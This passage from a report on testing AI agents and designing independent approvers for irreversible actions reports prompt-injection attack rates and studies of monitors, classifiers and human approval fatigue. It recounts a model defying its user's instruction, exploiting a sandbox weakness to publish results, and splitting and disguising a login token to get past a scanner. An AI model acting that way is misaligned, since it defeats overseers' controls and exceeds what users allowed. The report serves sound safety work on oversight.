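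The 3/*n* bound also fails against attackers, because it assumes that live cases arrive much as the recorded ones did, while an attacker looks for the rare case that fails and sends it on purpose. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, counted a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeded. By that measure, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol, according to the OpenAI system card. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an attacker in live use can also try repeatedly. Ordinary traffic may contain no attacks, so a team has to write them or hire someone to.

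Long runs give even a very reliable agent many chances to fail. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unauthorised deletion, a run of 1,000 independent steps has about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one. The steps of a real run also build on one another, and a model can work for hours towards a result that no single step would reveal.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI encountered this problem while using an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had not captured, which led OpenAI to pause access to the model.

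In one case, the model was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. A replay of their runs would have ended where the new model's dangerous behaviour began, so only a test that let the new model continue from there could have revealed it.

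In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running. A test that graded one tool call at a time might have passed every step, because each could look acceptable on its own.

Deployment Simulation regenerates one assistant turn, and in early trials Williams and colleagues gained little by simulating more. One turn may be enough for chat. In coding work, a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so the method covers fairly long runs. But the earlier turns always come from the recording, so a replay that starts at the tenth turn will miss a mistake the candidate would have made in the second.

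Surveys suggest that companies often have failures that their tests missed, though the figures are rough. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August survey of 140 people by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. Kota reports that in the October survey, 42% of those who test had failures that their tests missed, about half of which reached customers. Kota's range across the surveys is 42% to 52%, which does not match Plumb's 61%, so the questions or the respondents may have differed.

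The respondents were self-selected, and a company with 50 releases had more chances to report a failure than a company with one. The surveys also don't separate replay from other kinds of testing. They are fair evidence that many companies have had an agent fail after it passed a test, but they don't measure how often tested agents fail.

### Turning failures into new cases

A defender of replay testing can answer that each failure improves the next test. After the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access,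 and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations or the share caught. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but on a server with live work it could have caused serious disruption. OpenAI also says that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replay. If the safeguard catches nothing during a replay, it may therefore be because the model didn't misbehave.

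Fixing known failures may also leave their cause in place, which a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, calls "whack-a-mole". In a security test that OpenAI built after a real incident, Sol attacked a planted target outside its task in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In the broader coding replay, severe flags fell by only about half. The post argues that this pattern is hard to explain unless training fixed specific symptoms. OpenAI replies that it built no training exercises to target that security test. The post also understates Astra's gains on milder misbehaviour, calling the rate almost unchanged when OpenAI reports a fall from 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks. The cause of the pattern is unsettled, but the broad replay is the better guide to ordinary work because nobody designed it around one known failure.

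When an action is irreversible, a test added after a failure cannot undo the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the submission that its model had published on GitHub, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A new replay case can help stop the next model from publishing something, but those competitors already know the method. If the file had contained patient records, the first failure would have done all the harm.

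A company can get some test cases without suffering a loss itself. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion, for example, contains enough detail to build a test. Kota recommends giving a test agent one narrow task and placing invented records in neighbouring folders, to see whether the agent goes beyond its task. The most realistic cases come from a company's own near misses, in which an agent proposed a harmful deletion and something outside the agent blocked it.

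## Who can serve as an independent approver?

An independent approver, whose job is to refuse an agent's harmful proposals, can be a person, a set of fixed rules, a second AI model, or a combination of these. All of them make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the agent.

### Two error rates and a correlation

Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision about a share *p* of customer records, and an approver looking at the same records would be wrong about a share *q*. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and positive when the two tend to be wrong about the same records. The share that both get wrong is

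*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of AI models that judge the same statements. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, the agent makes 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 records. The number that get past the approver rises quickly with the correlation:

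| Correlation *r* | Errors both make, per 10,000 records | Share of the agent's errors that the approver stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 27 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 70 | 30% |
| 0.44 | 100 | 0% |

The correlation cannot go higher here, because the two cannot err together more often than the agent errs. In the last row, the approver is still right about 95% of all records but accepts every mistake the agent makes. A company therefore learns little from an approver's overall accuracy and has to measure how many bad proposals the approver refuses.

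Correlation accounted for about half of the shared errors in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, compared with 65 of the 70 in the example with *r* = 0.3. The models in the experiments were individually wrong much more often, so many of their errors coincided by chance. When the agent and the approver are both accurate, shared weaknesses cause a larger part of the errors that remain.

### How people handle approval requests

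Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the source of the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, also had Claude judge whether a human was involved in each of 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from customers' use of Anthropic's API. Based on the surrounding instructions and conversation, about 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. This is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

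The 0.8% figure could be too high or too low. Claude could not reliably tell real actions from simulated ones, and privacy restrictions kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the calls. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering, and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a company whose agents mostly write to customers should expect a much higher share of irreversible actions.

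A human was in the loop for 87% of calls in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for the newer ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring can work for code that a programmer can restore, but it can't stop a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

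Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading. To test whether they do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 143 of these commands (13.6%).

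The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so the owner of a production database might refuse more of these commands, but low stakes don't explain the decline. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that fewer prompts are safe.

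Some prompts also give people too little information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

People did better with clearer prompts in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but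 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which they had not asked it to do.

Another 35 participants in Yan's study set standing rules beforehand. They could have banned deletions, for example, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. Some of the approvals may have been right, since an unrequested action could be helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But the experiment suggests that people who want to keep control may put off a decision and then give in when the request arrives.

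### Double checks in hospitals, cockpits and bribery games

Hospitals have required second checks of medicines for decades. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban et al., 2021) reports direct observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses, and nurses almost always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed": one nurse had given the other information that could influence the result. An approver's check is also primed if they read an agent's reason for deleting customer 4817 before looking at the record.

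When the rules required nurses to double-check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each check took an average of 6.4 minutes. When it was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The study was observational, so the optional checks may have differed in other ways, but people may well check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a case needs it.

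Other medical evidence is mixed:

- In a simulated trial, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, and their co-authors found that two nurses caught more errors than one, though they still missed many.
- An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with a double check and 2.98 with a single one. Its authors doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.
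- In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses did the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the faulty step without noticing the fault.
- Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes the removal of mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors did not rise over 40 months among 4,417 children.

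The Hospital + Healthcare article attributes the problem to social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task they share. An approver may assume that the agent has already checked, and whoever instructed the agent may assume that the approver will. If both check less carefully, adding a second check can make the first one worse.

A related problem is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether a second person helps. Two-person flight crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction, and as likely to miss a problem the automation had failed to report. Training about the bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second.

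Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. A company therefore can't assume that naming someone as the responsible approver will make that person check more carefully.

Separation of duties is also meant to prevent dishonesty, and experiments with bribery games have tested whether it does. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that requiring two people to decide increased corrupt behaviour. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put two people on the bribing side and found no effect in a single round, but fewer bribes when the game was repeated. These results are less relevant to an agent's mistakes than to the risk that a manager and an approver agree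 to misuse the agent together.

### Fixed rules

A program that applies fixed rules avoids the fatigue and deference to colleagues that can affect human approvers. *APort Vault* (2026), for example, recorded no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 cases with a fixed-rule payment check. But such a program can only check conditions that someone has written down, and nobody can write a complete rule for deciding whether two customer records describe the same person.

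Fixed rules can also share the agent's errors. Suppose the agent treats records with the same name and address as duplicates, and the rule permits a deletion when another record has the same name and address. The rule will approve the deletion whenever a father and son with the same name live together. The agent and the rule are different kinds of software, but they rely on the same misleading evidence. A rule that blocks the deletion of any customer who has paid in the past 90 days would use different evidence and keep customer 4817's record.

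### Models that make the same mistakes

A second AI model can judge cases that are too varied for fixed rules. But models trained in similar ways on similar material tend to fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.46 among 15 current models on a mix of standard tests, and 0.38 on a harder test. With a correlation of 0.38, the approver in the earlier example would stop only about 13 of the agent's 100 errors.

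Using a model from another company as the approver helped only slightly, if at all, in two studies. On Chen's harder test, the correlation was 0.40 between models from the same maker and 0.38 between models from different makers. Gorbett and colleagues compared judgements extracted from the models' internal activity. With one extraction method, pairing different model families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. An approver's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its making different mistakes.

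An approver model from a different company can still make the same errors as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models, from Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

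Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The correction for near-duplicate replays also works for near-duplicate judges, and gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

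A majority vote of models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A company could let any one reviewer stop an irreversible action instead of holding a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so this rule would miss far fewer errors than a vote. It would also cause more false alarms. If 15 reviewers each wrongly refused 2% of good deletions independently, together they would refuse 26%. Some errors would still get through, since all 67 models in Chen's larger sample failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems.

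These tests use quiz questions with fixed answers, so their correlations are only a rough guide to how models judge deletions. A reviewer may also be biased towards proposals from an agent built on the same model. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models acting as judges preferred their own outputs.

### Claude Code's automatic approver

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code is a second-model approver in wide use. A classifier, which is itself a Claude model, examines actions that the simpler permission rules haven't already allowed. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. Its error rate depends heavily on the test:

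| Test | Cases | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Deliberately ambiguous permission scenarios | 128 | Missed 81% |

The first three rows date from an early version and the fourth from a later one. The last row comes from an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The 17% figure is the most relevant to honest mistakes by an agent, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

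In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history, a related action that the user had not requested.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, as might happen in L3M's exchange between agent and reviewer. It also keeps out most of the malicious text the agent may have read. On Anthropic's set of real cases of agents overstepping, the classifier did worse when it received the extra text.

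Without the tools' results, the classifier lacks facts it needs to judge some actions. If a user asks the agent to remove duplicates and the agent requests the deletion of customer 4817, the classifier can determine that the user authorised some deletions but not whether 4817 is a duplicate, because the customer records were in those results. An approver of deletions therefore needs to look up the record itself. Anthropic has since done something similar for code by giving the classifier the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

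Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% figure for its own testers, unless the review is much more careful than clicking on a permission prompt.

### Combining approvers

The study of testers also shows that the way a company combines two approvers matters a lot. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Both missed another 110. The formula gives a correlation of only about 0.09 for these figures, so the testers and the classifier were close to independent.

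If each command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, 110 of the 1,053 would have run, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. Adding the person would have stopped only six more commands despite the low correlation, because the person refused so few.

If the testers could have overruled the classifier, 916 commands would have run, including the 800 that it blocked and the testers approved as well as the 116 that it allowed. A person might look harder at a command that a classifier had already blocked, so the real number would probably be lower. But in one of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. The prompts didn't recommend an answer, and a clear warning might have helped.

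For irreversible actions, each approver should therefore be able to refuse, and no single approver should be able to cancel another's refusal. In the customer database, a fixed rule could first block the deletion of any customer with recent payments. A model could then compare the histories of the remaining pairs and refuse those that look like different people. A person would decide on the few that passed both checks. If that person thought the model had wrongly refused a deletion, a second person could review the evidence. Where the law requires a human decision, as for couriers' accounts in the EU, the rules and the model can only screen proposals.

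### Separation in name only

Two agents can have different names, prompts and credentials and still not be independent. The simplest case is a planner and an approver built on the same model. If the planner misreads an ambiguous address, the approver is likely to misread it too. A company can estimate this overlap by giving both agents the same cases, including known bad ones, and counting the errors they share.

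An approver can also share a source of instructions with the agent it checks. In many systems, a coordinating agent divides a job among other agents and writes their instructions. If a user asks for a list of inactive customers and the coordinator mistakenly tells one agent to delete them and another to check the deletions, the second agent will compare the deletions with the wrong instruction and find them correct. Anthropic describes the same problem in Claude Code. The coordinator's instruction looks like a user message to the agent that receives it, so the task seems fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the coordinator hands it over, while the user's request is still available for comparison.

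It is harder to notice when the agent and its approver share an operator. If the team that runs a deletion agent also writes the approver's prompt and chooses its model, it can loosen the prompt when the approver slows it down, and nobody could tell from the record of an individual approval. Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a program may not run it suggests having a different team control the approver's settings.

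Separation can also fail when approvers see an agent's work only in pieces. Suppose an agent asks on Monday to copy 5,000 patient records into an internal shared folder. One approver agrees, since the records stay inside the hospital and anyone can delete the copy. On Tuesday the agent asks to give an outside researcher access to the folder. A different approver sees a routine request about one user and agrees. Together the two steps export the records, but neither approver received an export request. The agent may not have planned this, because each step may have seemed a sensible response to a separate message.

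Adding approvers makes this worse if each one sees only a single step. The approver, or the gate that prepares the request, has to work out what will be true after the action. In this case, an outsider will be able to read 5,000 patient records. Working this out requires a record of the earlier steps, including those by other agents. Claude Code's classifier does part of this by treating a chain of commands as one action and by evaluating what a script does when the agent runs one it wrote earlier. It can't account for steps in a session it doesn't receive.

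Split tasks also affect the estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. Anthropic classified each call separately and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they formed. The copy and the change of access might each have counted as reversible.

Approving a whole plan before the agent starts avoids some of these problems. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely. The approval has to cover only the steps in the plan, so that the agent makes a new request for any other irreversible step.

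### What makes an approval informative

An approval is informative if it gives a company more reason to trust a proposal. Suppose 1% of an agent's deletion proposals are wrong. If the approver misses 86% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did, about 0.9% of the approved deletions are still wrong. If the approver misses 11%, the share falls to about 0.1%, but the log would show "approved" in both cases.

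Approvers should receive few enough requests to consider each one carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that frequent approval requests make people complacent, and that checking a sample of actions within firm limits can catch more errors. Sampling suits reversible actions and lets approvers concentrate on irreversible ones.

The approval request should show what the action will actually do. For customer 4817, it should show the name, the last payment, the active subscription and that the deletion is permanent, all taken from the database. The screen can hide the agent's reason until the approver has recorded a first judgement, so that the reason doesn't influence it.

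Approvers also need the authority to refuse an action, and the agent must not be able to get around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. Claude Code tells a blocked agent to look for a safer approach, and stops it after three blocks in a row. If an approver misses 17% of harmful actions and judges each attempt independently, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting one through. A refusal should therefore prohibit the effect, such as the loss of customer 4817's record, however the agent tries to cause it.

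Planted test cases show whether the approver is paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers harmless-looking proposals that contain a material error, and blocking those proposals from taking effect. One such case a week would give a company about 50 in a year. If the approver refused 45 of them, the true refusal rate would plausibly lie between 79% and 96%. The same test works when the approver is a model or a set of rules, and a company can run it much faster.

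Refusal rates from ordinary work are easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a low rate may mean a good agent or an inattentive approver. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also lists how long approvers take and how often they edit a proposal. If planted cases or later audits indicate that about 1% of proposals are wrong, an approver who has refused none of the last 1,000 is almost certainly approving bad ones. At eight requests a day, a company would need about four months to reach 1,000 requests, and several irreversible mistakes could happen in that time.
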